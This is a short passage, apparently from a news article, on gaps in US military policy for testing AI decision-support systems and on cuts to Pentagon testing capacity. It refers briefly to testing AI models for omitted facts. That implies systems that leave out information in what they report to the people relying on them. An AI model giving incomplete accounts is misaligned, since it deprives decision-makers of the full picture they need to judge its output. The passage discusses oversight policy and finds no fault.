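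Existing policy requires less. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy doesn't cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Last year's defence act set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and the team could choose to include tests for omitted facts. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians. Even if Congress required the tests, the Pentagon might not have enough people left to run them.
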